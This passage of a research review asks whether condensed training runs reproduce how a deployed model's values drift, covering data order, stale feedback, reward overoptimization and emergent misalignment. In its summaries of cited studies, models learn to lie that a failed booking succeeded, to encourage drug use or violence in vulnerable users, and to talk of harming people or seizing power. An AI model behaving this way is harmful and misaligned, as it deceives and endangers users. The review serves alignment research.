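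The law predicts lost abilities, but a model can pick up a new value without losing any ability that the benchmarks measure. A large difference in KL between the two runs would be good evidence that they have diverged, but equal KL is weak evidence that they agree.

### One corpus in ten arrangements

Chen (2026) directly tested contradictory data in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*. The training set had two halves of 864 competition mathematics problems each. The answers in half A were correct, and those in half B were all too high by 1. No problem appeared in both halves, and nothing in a prompt showed which convention applied. Chen trained Qwen2.5-7B on both halves for 324 steps in ten arrangements, with three runs of each.

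Chen then tested the models on 200 new problems, sampling four answers to each and scoring them against both conventions. The sum of the two scores measures how often the model solved a problem under either convention. The table gives the share of those solutions that followed convention B, first for training with a learning rate that decayed to zero along a cosine curve, then for training with a constant one.

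| Arrangement | Share of B, cosine | Share of B, constant |
|---|---|---|
| A and B mixed in every batch | 0.413 | 0.363 |
| Alternating every step | 0.449 | 0.425 |
| Alternating blocks of 3 steps | 0.413 | 0.451 |
| Blocks of 6 steps | 0.436 | 0.459 |
| Blocks of 9 steps | 0.414 | 0.450 |
| Blocks of 18 steps | 0.426 | 0.482 |
| Blocks of 27 steps | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Batches of A or B in random order | 0.425 | 0.585 |
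| Blocks of 54 steps | 0.492 | 0.816 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.869 | 0.850 |

Excluding the two most grouped arrangements, the shares span a range of 0.042 with the cosine schedule and 0.222 with the constant learning rate. The alternating runs all ended on a block of B. In the run with 54-step blocks, that last block accounts for 17% of the cumulative learning rate if the rate is constant, but less than 1% if it follows a cosine down to zero. With the cosine schedule, the last block moves the weights so little that it can hardly override the earlier ones.

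The fully grouped run barely changed between schedules. Chen attributes this to the length of the blocks, but this run also trained in two stages, each with its own schedule, so B had a full-strength learning rate. In a separate check, splitting one cosine schedule into two without changing the data order changed the share by 0.116.

Update streams may restart the learning-rate schedule in the same way. If each cycle has its own schedule, the model always starts training on the newest feedback at a high learning rate. Combining the cycles into one run with a single long decay would remove much of the stream's order effect, even if the batches stayed in their original order.

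The models' ability to solve problems changed much less than their choice of convention. Across twelve setups, including models that had seen only one half, the sum of the two scores varied by 9.7% of its average, while the share of B ranged from 0.04 to 0.87. Chen also compared the mixed and fully grouped runs problem by problem. Of the 386 cases that both solved, 179 switched from A to B and only 7 from B to A. A benchmark that accepted either answer would have shown almost no difference. When Chen marked the convention in each prompt, the order effect nearly disappeared.

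Grouping did briefly reduce ability. When a model that had learned A began training on B, the combined score fell from 0.490 to 0.346 within four steps, then recovered to 0.419. The convention changed later, mostly between steps 12 and 32. A run that merged those steps might not show the dip.

These results come mainly from one model and one artificial conflict. Three runs per arrangement are too few to resolve the span of 0.042 under the cosine schedule, so order may still have an effect there. The shares also varied little under a cosine schedule on a second dataset, which mixed numerals with spelled-out numbers, both correct, but Chen did not repeat that test at a constant learning rate.

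### Sorting from easy to hard

A *curriculum* sorts training data, usually from easy examples to hard ones. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this helps. According to LeDoux (2026), *The Order Is The Message*, Bengio and colleagues reported faster learning and better generalization in 2009, but Wu and colleagues ran thousands of ordering experiments in 2021 and found only marginal benefits when the data were clean and training was long.

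The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the disagreement. Chen cites a study in which Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.5 billion weights. A curriculum did better than shuffling at a constant learning rate but lost much of its advantage when the rate decayed. If a laboratory sorts a stream from easiest to hardest, the hardest requests have the most influence on the final model when the learning rate is constant and the least when it decays.

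Order can matter much more for a network trained from scratch. LeDoux trained small networks on modular arithmetic, using 0.3% of all possible problems. With two fixed orders, each repeated on every pass through the data, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems after 487 and 659 passes. With the same examples reshuffled on every pass, accuracy was still 0.30% after 5,000 passes. One of the two fixed orders was chosen at random, so sorting by difficulty was not the cause.

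LeDoux attributes the result to small order effects that add up when the order repeats and largely cancel when the data are reshuffled. Sweeney calculated a similar buildup for cycles that always begin with the same kind of data. The effect is probably much smaller when a deployed model learns from a live stream, because the stream doesn't repeat the same data hundreds of times and the model already has most of its abilities.

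### Traces of when something was learned

A model trained on data in sequence also retains information about the order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, whose names they had replaced with invented ones. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group after another. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, to distinguish people in the first group from people in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time, even for people who were not in its training data.

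The average activations of the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. When the model trained on one group again, that group moved to the most recent end. More training on a group also moved it in that direction, so a group's position does not depend only on when the model trained on it. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its activations did not fully explain the ordering.

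After 30 more passes through all six groups in shuffled order, about 15,000 steps, the probe still distinguished the first group from the last about 63% of the time. When the data were mixed from the start, it did no better than the 50% expected by chance. Some effects of order can therefore last far longer than the difference along the bracket, most of which faded within sixteen steps in Sweeney's experiments.

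A condensed run that shuffles the stream would therefore lack a trace that the reference model has, even if both models gave the same answers on every value test. It is unclear whether this difference affects behavior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report which of two training stages a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of names left out of that fine-tuning. They did not show that models use this information without such training, but they suggest that a model might use it to recognize and resist recently inserted beliefs.

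## Stale feedback when a model's own outputs are the training data

Sorting or shuffling a log doesn't change the examples in it. Feedback on a deployed model is different because users can react only to what the current version shows them, so each update changes the next round of training data. If a laboratory merges ten update cycles by collecting ten cycles' worth of feedback at once, all of that feedback concerns the starting version. By the end of the round, the model is training on reactions to answers it may no longer give.

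In a small example, a coding assistant asks a clarifying question on 1% of risky tasks and makes an edit on the rest. A question earns a reward of 1 and an edit earns 0. The model has one weight, the log-odds of asking, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of a question. Simple reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average. When the data come from a version of the model that asked with probability p, training raises the log-odds in proportion to p(1−p). At p = 0.01 the increase is very small, because the data contain hardly any questions to reward.

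If each cycle adds 12p(1−p) to the log-odds, where p is the current share of questions, ten cycles with fresh feedback raise that share from 1% to 27%. A merged round does ten times as much training on the first version's data, which adds 120 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1.19, and raises the share to only 3.2%. A merged round can also overshoot. If the model starts at 50% and each cycle adds 2p(1−p), ten fresh cycles end at 94% and the merged round at 99.3%, because the old data still add 0.5 per cycle's worth of training after the model has mostly learned the behavior.

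A laboratory with the stored logs of a real stream is better off, because it already has the later versions' data. In this example, pooling the logs of all ten cycles gives 27% again, provided the program compares each reward with the average for its cycle. The match won't be as exact for a model with many weights. The logs also don't record how users would have reacted under a different reward, so a laboratory that wants to try one has to collect new feedback, probably from simulated users.

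### How staleness builds up and resets

*Staleness* is the number of training steps between the model version that produced the data and the version being trained on it. The *synchronization interval*, S, is the number of training steps between collections of fresh data from the updated model. With S = 16, staleness rises by one per step, from 0 on the first step after a refresh to 15 on the last, then returns to 0 at the next refresh. The average is (S−1)/2, or 7.5 steps. At S = 1, training is fully on-policy.

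Staleness is measured in steps, but the mismatch between the data and the model depends on how far those steps moved the weights. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the interval and the learning rate together in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

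GRPO also has a built-in limit on updates, called *clipping*. For each token, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the version that wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved too far in the direction that training favors, usually by more than 20%, the token stops contributing to the update.

### A limit on S·η and a budget for collapse

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each step used 256 prompts, with eight answers per prompt. They called a run collapsed when its average reward dropped abruptly and severely. The table shows the training step at which they recorded a collapse, with learning rates in units of 10⁻⁷. The two models gave identical results.

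| Learning rate η (10⁻⁷) | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 | stable | stable | 320 |

Collapse depended on S·η, the product of the interval and the learning rate. In the same units, every run with a product of 16 or less was stable, and every run with 32 or more collapsed. In further runs of the 3B model at S = 32, a learning rate of 0.8 (a product of 25.6) was still stable after about 1,400 steps, which narrowed the gap. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

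Whatever the interval, every run that collapsed did so when its cumulative learning rate (the step number times the learning rate) reached 320. Cutting the learning rate from 10 to 1 at S = 32 postponed the collapse from step 32 to step 320 but did not prevent it. Rewards in unstable runs can rise at first, so a long period of improvement is weak evidence that a run is stable.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B, also had a fixed budget when trained on other mathematics problems at S = 16, but the budget was twice as large, at 640. At a learning rate of 1, the model remained stable for about 800 steps.

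The exact agreement in the table is partly due to coarse measurement. Song and colleagues recorded collapses only when a new version began producing data, so at S = 32 the first possible reading was step 32. If the models drifted at a constant speed, the Llama results would fit any budget between 288 and 320. Most settings had only one run, though three random seeds at S = 32 on the 3B model gave the same collapse times.

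### Why the error grows with S·η

Song and colleagues also derived a limit on the error that stale data introduce into the gradient. If k is the number of steps since the last refresh, then

size of the error ≤ C × U × kη

U is the largest movement of the model's weights in one step, divided by η. C measures how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the model that produces the data. One part of C comes from the changed model producing different answers, and the other comes from the ratios in GRPO's formula, which weight the same answers differently.

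The bound relies on the fact that two versions of the model with nearly equal weights produce nearly the same data. The error therefore can't be large until training has moved the model some distance from the version that generated the answers. A refresh resets that distance to zero. Averaged over a cycle, the bound is proportional to η(S−1)/2.

Song and colleagues suggest that the stale error can cause a collapse by pushing the model farther in the direction it has just moved. A bound on the error's size doesn't explain a collapse, since errors in random directions would largely cancel. Above a certain value of S·η, this feedback sustains itself from one cycle to the next. AdamW divides each step by the typical gradient size, so a steady drift covers about the same distance per unit of cumulative learning rate. After a fixed cumulative learning rate, the model then leaves the region where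 the old data are useful, which would explain the budget. They did not measure the direction of the stale error or of the drift, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### How far rounds can be merged

Song and colleagues did not study deployment cycles, but their limit suggests an inference about condensed runs. S·η is the cumulative learning rate between two refreshes. If it has a ceiling, there is also a limit to how far a model can safely move on one round of data. Smaller steps don't raise that limit, because halving η and doubling S leaves the product unchanged.

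Suppose each cycle of a stream takes 16 steps at a learning rate of 1 in the units above, so the product of steps and learning rate is 16. Merging two cycles raises the product to 32, at which the Llama models collapsed. If the stream's learning rate were ten times lower, a laboratory could merge 16 cycles and keep the product at 25.6. It would then need 55 rounds of fresh feedback to replace 870 cycles, about twice the 26 weekly rounds it might have hoped for.

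Larger batches may not avoid the ceiling either. Under the square-root rule for Adam, merging K steps into one raises the learning rate by a factor of only √K, so S·η grows more slowly than the amount of data. But in Song and colleagues' model, the ceiling is proportional to the gradient noise, which falls by a factor of √K when the batch grows K-fold. These effects cancel, so merging K cycles brings the run K times closer to the ceiling whether the merged cycle uses more steps or larger batches. All their runs used the same batch size, so this prediction is untested in their setup.

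A run below the ceiling can still differ from the reference run. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on the age of the data. Higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly when data could be up to eight versions old. A laboratory that merges rounds could therefore see values change more slowly than they did in the deployed model, with no collapse to reveal the difference.

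A laboratory can also make the opposite error by refreshing its data after every step. The deployed system takes several steps between refreshes, unless each of its cycles has only one step, so refreshing more often would remove staleness that is part of the stream.

### Stable at 64 steps in one study, collapsed at 32 in another

Two studies of GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion weights seem to contradict each other. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the data 8, 16 or 32 steps behind the model. Training collapsed near steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, while a run with fresh data remained stable. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (October 2026) trained for 8,000 steps with intervals from 8 to 128. GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 42.6% at an interval of 8, 42.2% at 64 and 39.0% at 128.

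Differences in how the two papers counted staleness explain little. At an interval of 64, Zhang and Zhang's staleness rose from 0 to 63 steps and then reset, so it averaged 31.5 steps, almost the same as Xu and colleagues' lag of 32. The learning rate was also the same, at 10 in the units above. The product of learning rate and interval was therefore 640, or 25 times the highest value at which the Llama models were stable.

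Neither study tested why the results differ, but their settings might explain it. Zhang and Zhang penalized KL divergence from the starting model ten times as heavily, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, which would oppose a steady drift. They also used 32 prompts per step instead of 256. In Song and colleagues' model, the extra noise from the smaller batch would raise the ceiling by a factor of about 2.8, which is far too little to explain the difference on its own. Xu and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, which made them less varied than the model's own probabilities imply and so added a second mismatch. But Song and colleagues still saw collapses at a temperature of 1, the same temperature Zhang and Zhang used.

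Clipping may be more important. Zhang and Zhang used the ratio of the current model's probabilities to those recorded when it generated the answers, so clipping limited the total movement since the last refresh. If a program recalculates the old probabilities with newer weights, the ratios start again near 1 and clipping limits that movement much less. In Zhang and Zhang's runs, the measured gap between the GRPO model and the version that generated its data hardly grew when the refresh interval rose from 8 to 128.

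Their test on a fixed set of answers fits this explanation. Over 400 steps without fresh data, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on one benchmark from 33.0% to only 39.6%, while a version with a correction for stale data reached 58.3% by step 240. Ordinary GRPO was stable largely because it learned so little. A condensed run protected in this way might stay stable but miss most of the change the laboratory wanted to study.

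The disagreement also means no published value of S·η is safe for every system. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse sweep of intervals and learning rates on the actual model, then a test over the full intended length.

### What corrections for stale data restore

The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. In the coding assistant example, the weighted update equals the on-policy update on average. But only 1% of the original examples are questions, so once the model asks questions 27% of the time, each of those examples counts 27 times. A few of them can then determine the whole update.

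The problem is much worse for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000. Practical methods therefore weight each token separately and cap the weights, which reduces the noise but no longer gives the exact on-policy gradient. With a cap of 2, Zhang and Zhang raised GRPO's accuracy at an interval of 128 from 39.0% to 40.7%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy it had lost.

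Their own method, GGPO, avoids these weights. It scores each answer by its reward minus a penalty for how much more likely the answer is than under a reference model, then compares scores for the same prompt. The program updates the reference model every 160 steps. GGPO's accuracy was 46.6% at an interval of 8 and 46.4% at 128. These corrections let a model learn longer from old data, but not indefinitely. On the fixed set of answers, GGPO peaked at 59.8% at step 240 and fell to 48.3% by step 400, while GRPO with capped weights fell from 58.3% to 42.7% over the same steps.

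Xu and colleagues found that successive gradients were almost perpendicular when the data was fresh, with a cosine usually between −0.05 and 0.05, but increasingly pointed along the same line when it was stale. At a lag of 8, this alignment rose sharply at about step 180, some 40 steps before the collapse. Song and colleagues found alignment a less useful warning near the stability limit, where it rose only shortly before the reward fell. Xu and colleagues' method, GAC, shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along the previous one when the cosine's absolute value exceeds 0.05, and skips the step when it reaches 0.3. At a lag of 16, GAC raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 48.0% to 53.7%, compared with 53.8% using fresh data.

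In a condensed run, GAC might suppress the drift under study. A small flaw in a live reward, such as the one that made Composer avoid risky edits, can push the model in the same direction for weeks. This would align successive gradients even without staleness.

All of these experiments measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the corrections restore a model's values. Reweighting also cannot supply feedback that is missing from the log, such as reactions to flattery when the old version never flattered a user.

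### Refreshing the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores often come from a second network, the *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This model can also become outdated, because the main model changes during training and begins to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Some of these answers get high scores even though people would not prefer them. Training that exploits these errors is called *reward overoptimization*. Iterated RLHF is meant to limit this by collecting new preferences on the latest outputs and retraining the reward model each round.

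Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a language model with 410 million weights. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion weights, stood in for human judges and supplied the "true" score. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the main model for 6,000 steps. They varied what each round inherited from earlier ones:

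- **Preference data:** the new reward model learned from the latest data only, from all the data so far, or from a sample of fixed size. Using all the data worked best.
- **Reward models:** the program used the latest one or combined it with its predecessors, by averaging their scores or weights or by taking the lowest score. With small reward models, this made little difference. Larger ones benefited more from averaging the scores or taking the lowest.
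- **The main model:** each round restarted from the original model, continued from the latest one, or started from a point between the previous round's start and finish. Restarting was the most reliable.

In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. Later rounds reduced this problem, and the reward model's scores came closer to the true ones. Most of the gains came within three rounds, but some overoptimization remained after four.

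Continuing from the latest model, as a live update stream does, gave the worst results. The model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had also become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of answers to choose from. An early mistake can therefore persist in a stream even after the feedback improves.

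Wolf and colleagues compared successive rounds, each of which added both training and data. They did not compare four short rounds with one long round of the same total length. In the first round, however, the true score fell when the model was optimized too far against a single reward model, which suggests that a long merged round would risk the same decline.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment on values. The researchers trained the safety-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model held conversations, the users rated them, and the program trained the model on the ratings. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or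 bad label for each answer, not a pair of answers to compare.

The simulated users rewarded some harmful behavior. In one setting, a booking tool failed without users seeing it, and they tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval. This behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

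In a second experiment in the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while responding appropriately to everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so a laboratory comparing two runs with such tests could miss the difference.

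In most settings, the starting model almost never behaved this way, so KTO could reinforce the behavior only when random variation in the model's answers produced it. Each round would then make a rewarded answer more common in the next round's data, as in the clarifying-questions example. A single merged round would probably contain too few of these answers to produce the same change. Training on a sample of users could have a similar effect, because a sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users.

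### Deploying after every step or after many

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose outputs change the data they later learn from. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares *greedy deployment*, which releases the model after every gradient step, with *lazy deployment*, which takes many steps between releases. The comparison is about whether each schedule reaches a *stable point*, a model that best fits the data it produces.

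One of their examples is a service that predicts travel times. If it predicts a short trip, more people take the route and the trip becomes longer. Suppose the usual time is 30 minutes and every extra minute in the prediction shortens the actual trip by half a minute. A service that starts by predicting 40 minutes will observe trips of 25. If it retrains fully before each release, its predictions go from 40 to 25, then 32.5, then 28.75, and eventually settle at 30. If it releases after every small step, they fall smoothly from 40 to 30 and never go below it.

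Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that greedy and lazy deployment both converge to the stable point if the loss has a single, well-curved minimum and the model's influence on its data is weak enough. The error of greedy deployment shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k releases. Lazy deployment can need far fewer releases, but it has to collect more and more data between them. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model's influence on its data was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes both schedules for data distributions that vary over time.

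The proofs give limited reassurance about language models, whose losses have many minima. When the influence is too strong, even gradient descent with unlimited data may never settle. A laboratory also usually wants to know what a model is like after six months of updates, when it may still be far from any stable point. In the travel example, a condensed run that stopped after one full retraining would predict 25 minutes, a value the smooth run never reaches.

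## How step size and amount of training affect misalignment

Collecting feedback less often changes the training data as well as the steps, so researchers have to keep the data fixed to isolate the effect of the steps on a model's values. Most experiments that do this study emergent misalignment. For example, researchers fine-tune a well-behaved model to write code with undisclosed security flaws, then ask it about unrelated matters. Some models start talking about hurting people or seizing power, although neither topic appears in the training data.

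### Different schedules, similar misalignment

The closest evidence in favor of condensing comes from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using several learning-rate schedules. Some runs used cosine decay, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps. In others, the learning rate rose and fell in cycles, with constant or shrinking peaks.

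Learning-rate schedules with warm-up, cosine decay or restarts can move the large steps to a different part of the run without changing the amount of training. In their usual forms, a linear warm-up and a cosine decay to zero both average half the peak rate. With the same peak rate and total number of steps, a run with 80 warm-up steps therefore has the same cumulative learning rate as a run with 5, and restarts don't change it either.

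Zhang and colleagues tested whether any schedule could teach the model the bad advice equally well but leave it better aligned. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, and recorded the largest gap in score. The gap was 16 points on 24 questions from earlier research, but only 4.1 points on 200 ordinary user questions and 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful behavior. When they cut the set of 320 down to 24, the gap rose to 14 points, so most of the 16-point gap was noise from using so few questions. A laboratory that compared a condensed run with a reference run on two dozen questions could easily mistake such noise for a real difference between schedules.

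Training loss seemed to matter more than the schedule. Models that had learned the bad advice better were more misaligned. The correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 harmfulness questions and 0.51 on the 200 user questions. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different bad tasks moves the weights in similar directions, and that blends of the resulting models are still harmful. This may explain why the schedule matters so little. If even different tasks change the weights in similar ways, training on the same task with fewer, larger updates probably does too.

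The schedule test is limited to one model, one dataset and LoRA adapters. Every run used the same fixed data in about the same number of steps, so none of them merged small updates into fewer, larger ones. The measure also ignores pairs of runs with nearly equal losses if the more misaligned run has the slightly lower loss.

A laboratory could still apply this result by stopping the condensed run when its training loss equals that of the reference run. This would work best for supervised fine-tuning on stored data, because in reinforcement learning the loss doesn't measure how much of a behavior the model has learned, and the data change during training.

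### Misalignment after the task is learned

Other experiments have tracked how misalignment changes with more training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also used LoRA. One pass through the data took about 40 steps. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, they trained a control version of each model on secure code. Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its control.

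Schreiber and Goldstein trained most of the models twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. A laboratory that tests a condensing method on a small model may therefore see no misalignment in either run, and would then learn little about a model the size of Composer 2.

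Schreiber and Goldstein then tested versions of the model saved during each of the seven misaligned runs. The table shows, for each run, the last saved version that did not differ significantly from its control and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

| Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion |
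| 8 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion |
| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion |
| 32 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. The true onset may be somewhat earlier, because a model can become slightly misaligned before the difference is statistically significant, and the search picked the latest version that passed. The onset also varies by chance. In the two reference runs of Qwen3-235B, the last safe steps were 24 and 12, a difference of almost a third of the training.

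Misalignment came much earlier when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned. For 11 of them, the last safe version came from one of the first four steps, and the other had no safe version. Many of the test's unfinished sentences concern harm and human safety, which are closely related to bad medical advice but only indirectly related to insecure code.

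Different values can also change at different times within one run. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, the sentence test detected no misalignment up to step 36. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had dropped significantly soon after step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task.

### Smaller steps or less training

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not pick a checkpoint from earlier in GPT-4o's fine-tuning. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This shrank the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

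This result could mean that small steps are safer than large ones, which would count against condensing, or it could reflect less training overall. If the number of steps stayed the same, the cumulative learning rate also fell to 3% of its usual value, and training may have ended before the onset of misalignment, as it did in the open models when training stopped early. Testing step size alone would require the same amount of training in both runs, which here means about 33 times as many steps at the low rate. Schreiber and Goldstein did not make that comparison, but their result suggests that the default settings train GPT-4o far longer than the task requires.

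*BLOCK-EM* (2026) unintentionally came close to such a comparison. Its method prevents emergent misalignment by restricting certain internal features of a model during fine-tuning. For one pass through the data, the learning rate fell linearly from 0.000075 to zero. For longer runs, the researchers used a constant rate of 0.0000375 to keep the total movement in the first pass roughly the same, and the cumulative learning rate over that pass is equal under both schedules. They did not compare the two versions of the first pass, and they stated that none of their conclusions depended on that comparison.

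The amount of training did affect misalignment. The method worked well for one pass, but misalignment returned when training continued for several. A condensed run that covers too little training could therefore make a safeguard look permanent when it only delays the problem.

### Safety loss from harmless data

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first drew wide attention to this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and both models became less safe. Training on harmful data had a larger effect. With ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, they got GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow nearly any harmful instruction.

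Some of this damage comes from poorly chosen training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama models' unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. The models remained just as useful. All three settings affect the total amount of training, so the improvement can't be attributed to step size alone.

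Kwak and colleagues also preserved safety by keeping a running average of the weights during training. The average lags behind the newest weights, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. A laboratory might use the same technique to stabilize the large steps of a condensed run, but the run could then fail to reproduce the deployed model's decline in safety.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples chosen mainly for their unusually large gradients. The model's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, rose from 1.2 to about 3.5 with examples from Alpaca and 3.7 with examples from Dolly. With 100 random examples, it hardly changed. When they varied the settings one at a time, harmfulness increased with the learning rate but leveled off above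 0.00005, so a lab working in that range might see no effect of step size.

Batch size had a less regular effect, with batches of 10 to 20 examples doing the most harm. One pass through 100 examples takes ten steps with batches of 10 but only two with batches of 50. If the learning rate stayed the same, the larger batches meant less training, which might explain why they did less harm, but not why batches below 10 also did less. In another test, Guan and colleagues used a set of 2,000 examples in which the selected examples made up only 1%, and smaller batches were clearly more harmful. A condensed run would normally raise the learning rate along with the batch size, so these results don't show whether merging updates changes safety when the learning rate is scaled correctly.

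Fine-tuning on ordinary examples can be enough to make some models comply with harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a model that initially fulfilled none of the harmful requests in a standard test but fulfilled 83% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. When the researchers chose the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it still fulfilled 54%. Llama-2-7B-Chat may have resisted random examples better because its safety training included repeated rounds of RLHF.

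The remaining damage fits the earlier formula for forgetting. In a model that has thoroughly learned to refuse, the conflict between gradients has little effect, and one large step should do about as much damage as several small steps that together cover the same distance.

Safety can improve early in fine-tuning and then decline. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training on human-written answers with training on the model's own answers, which reduced safety much less. When trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model became safer during the first pass, but further training left it slightly less safe than it began. Merging the whole run into a single step would hide this reversal.

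### When expressed values change

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied models' values through the opinions they express on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change, rather than through refusals. The researchers asked 550 questions at regular points during training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. For each topic, they measured how far the probability of each position moved and what fraction of training passed before that probability came close to its highest or lowest value.

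During supervised fine-tuning, models' opinions often changed very early. Researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training, about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes over the data. If the same run were merged into ten equal steps, nearly the whole change would happen in the first step. A laboratory studying how values change should therefore merge fewer updates at the start.

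The models mostly adopted the opinions in the training answers. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, and models trained on Alpaca became more supportive. Opinions changed early in these experiments, but misalignment from insecure code appeared late. This may be because the WildChat answers express the opinions directly, whereas a model has to generalize a long way from insecure code to violence.

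The early shift may be less relevant to a deployed model, because Bhatia and colleagues started supervised fine-tuning from models that had only been pretrained, and a deployed model is already past that stage. In a stream of updates, rapid changes may be more likely after the developer changes the reward or a new group of users arrives.

After supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues applied preference training on standard datasets. This usually changed opinions much less, though one method, SimPO, still raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. The better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differed in style, not opinion. When the researchers instead used pairs of answers with opposite opinions and rewarded support for immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for moving away from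 the starting model, did not change it. A laboratory that replaces the reinforcement learning in a stream of updates with DPO, which takes less compute, may therefore get different values from the same preferences, even if it matches the number and size of the steps.

### Jumping past the onset

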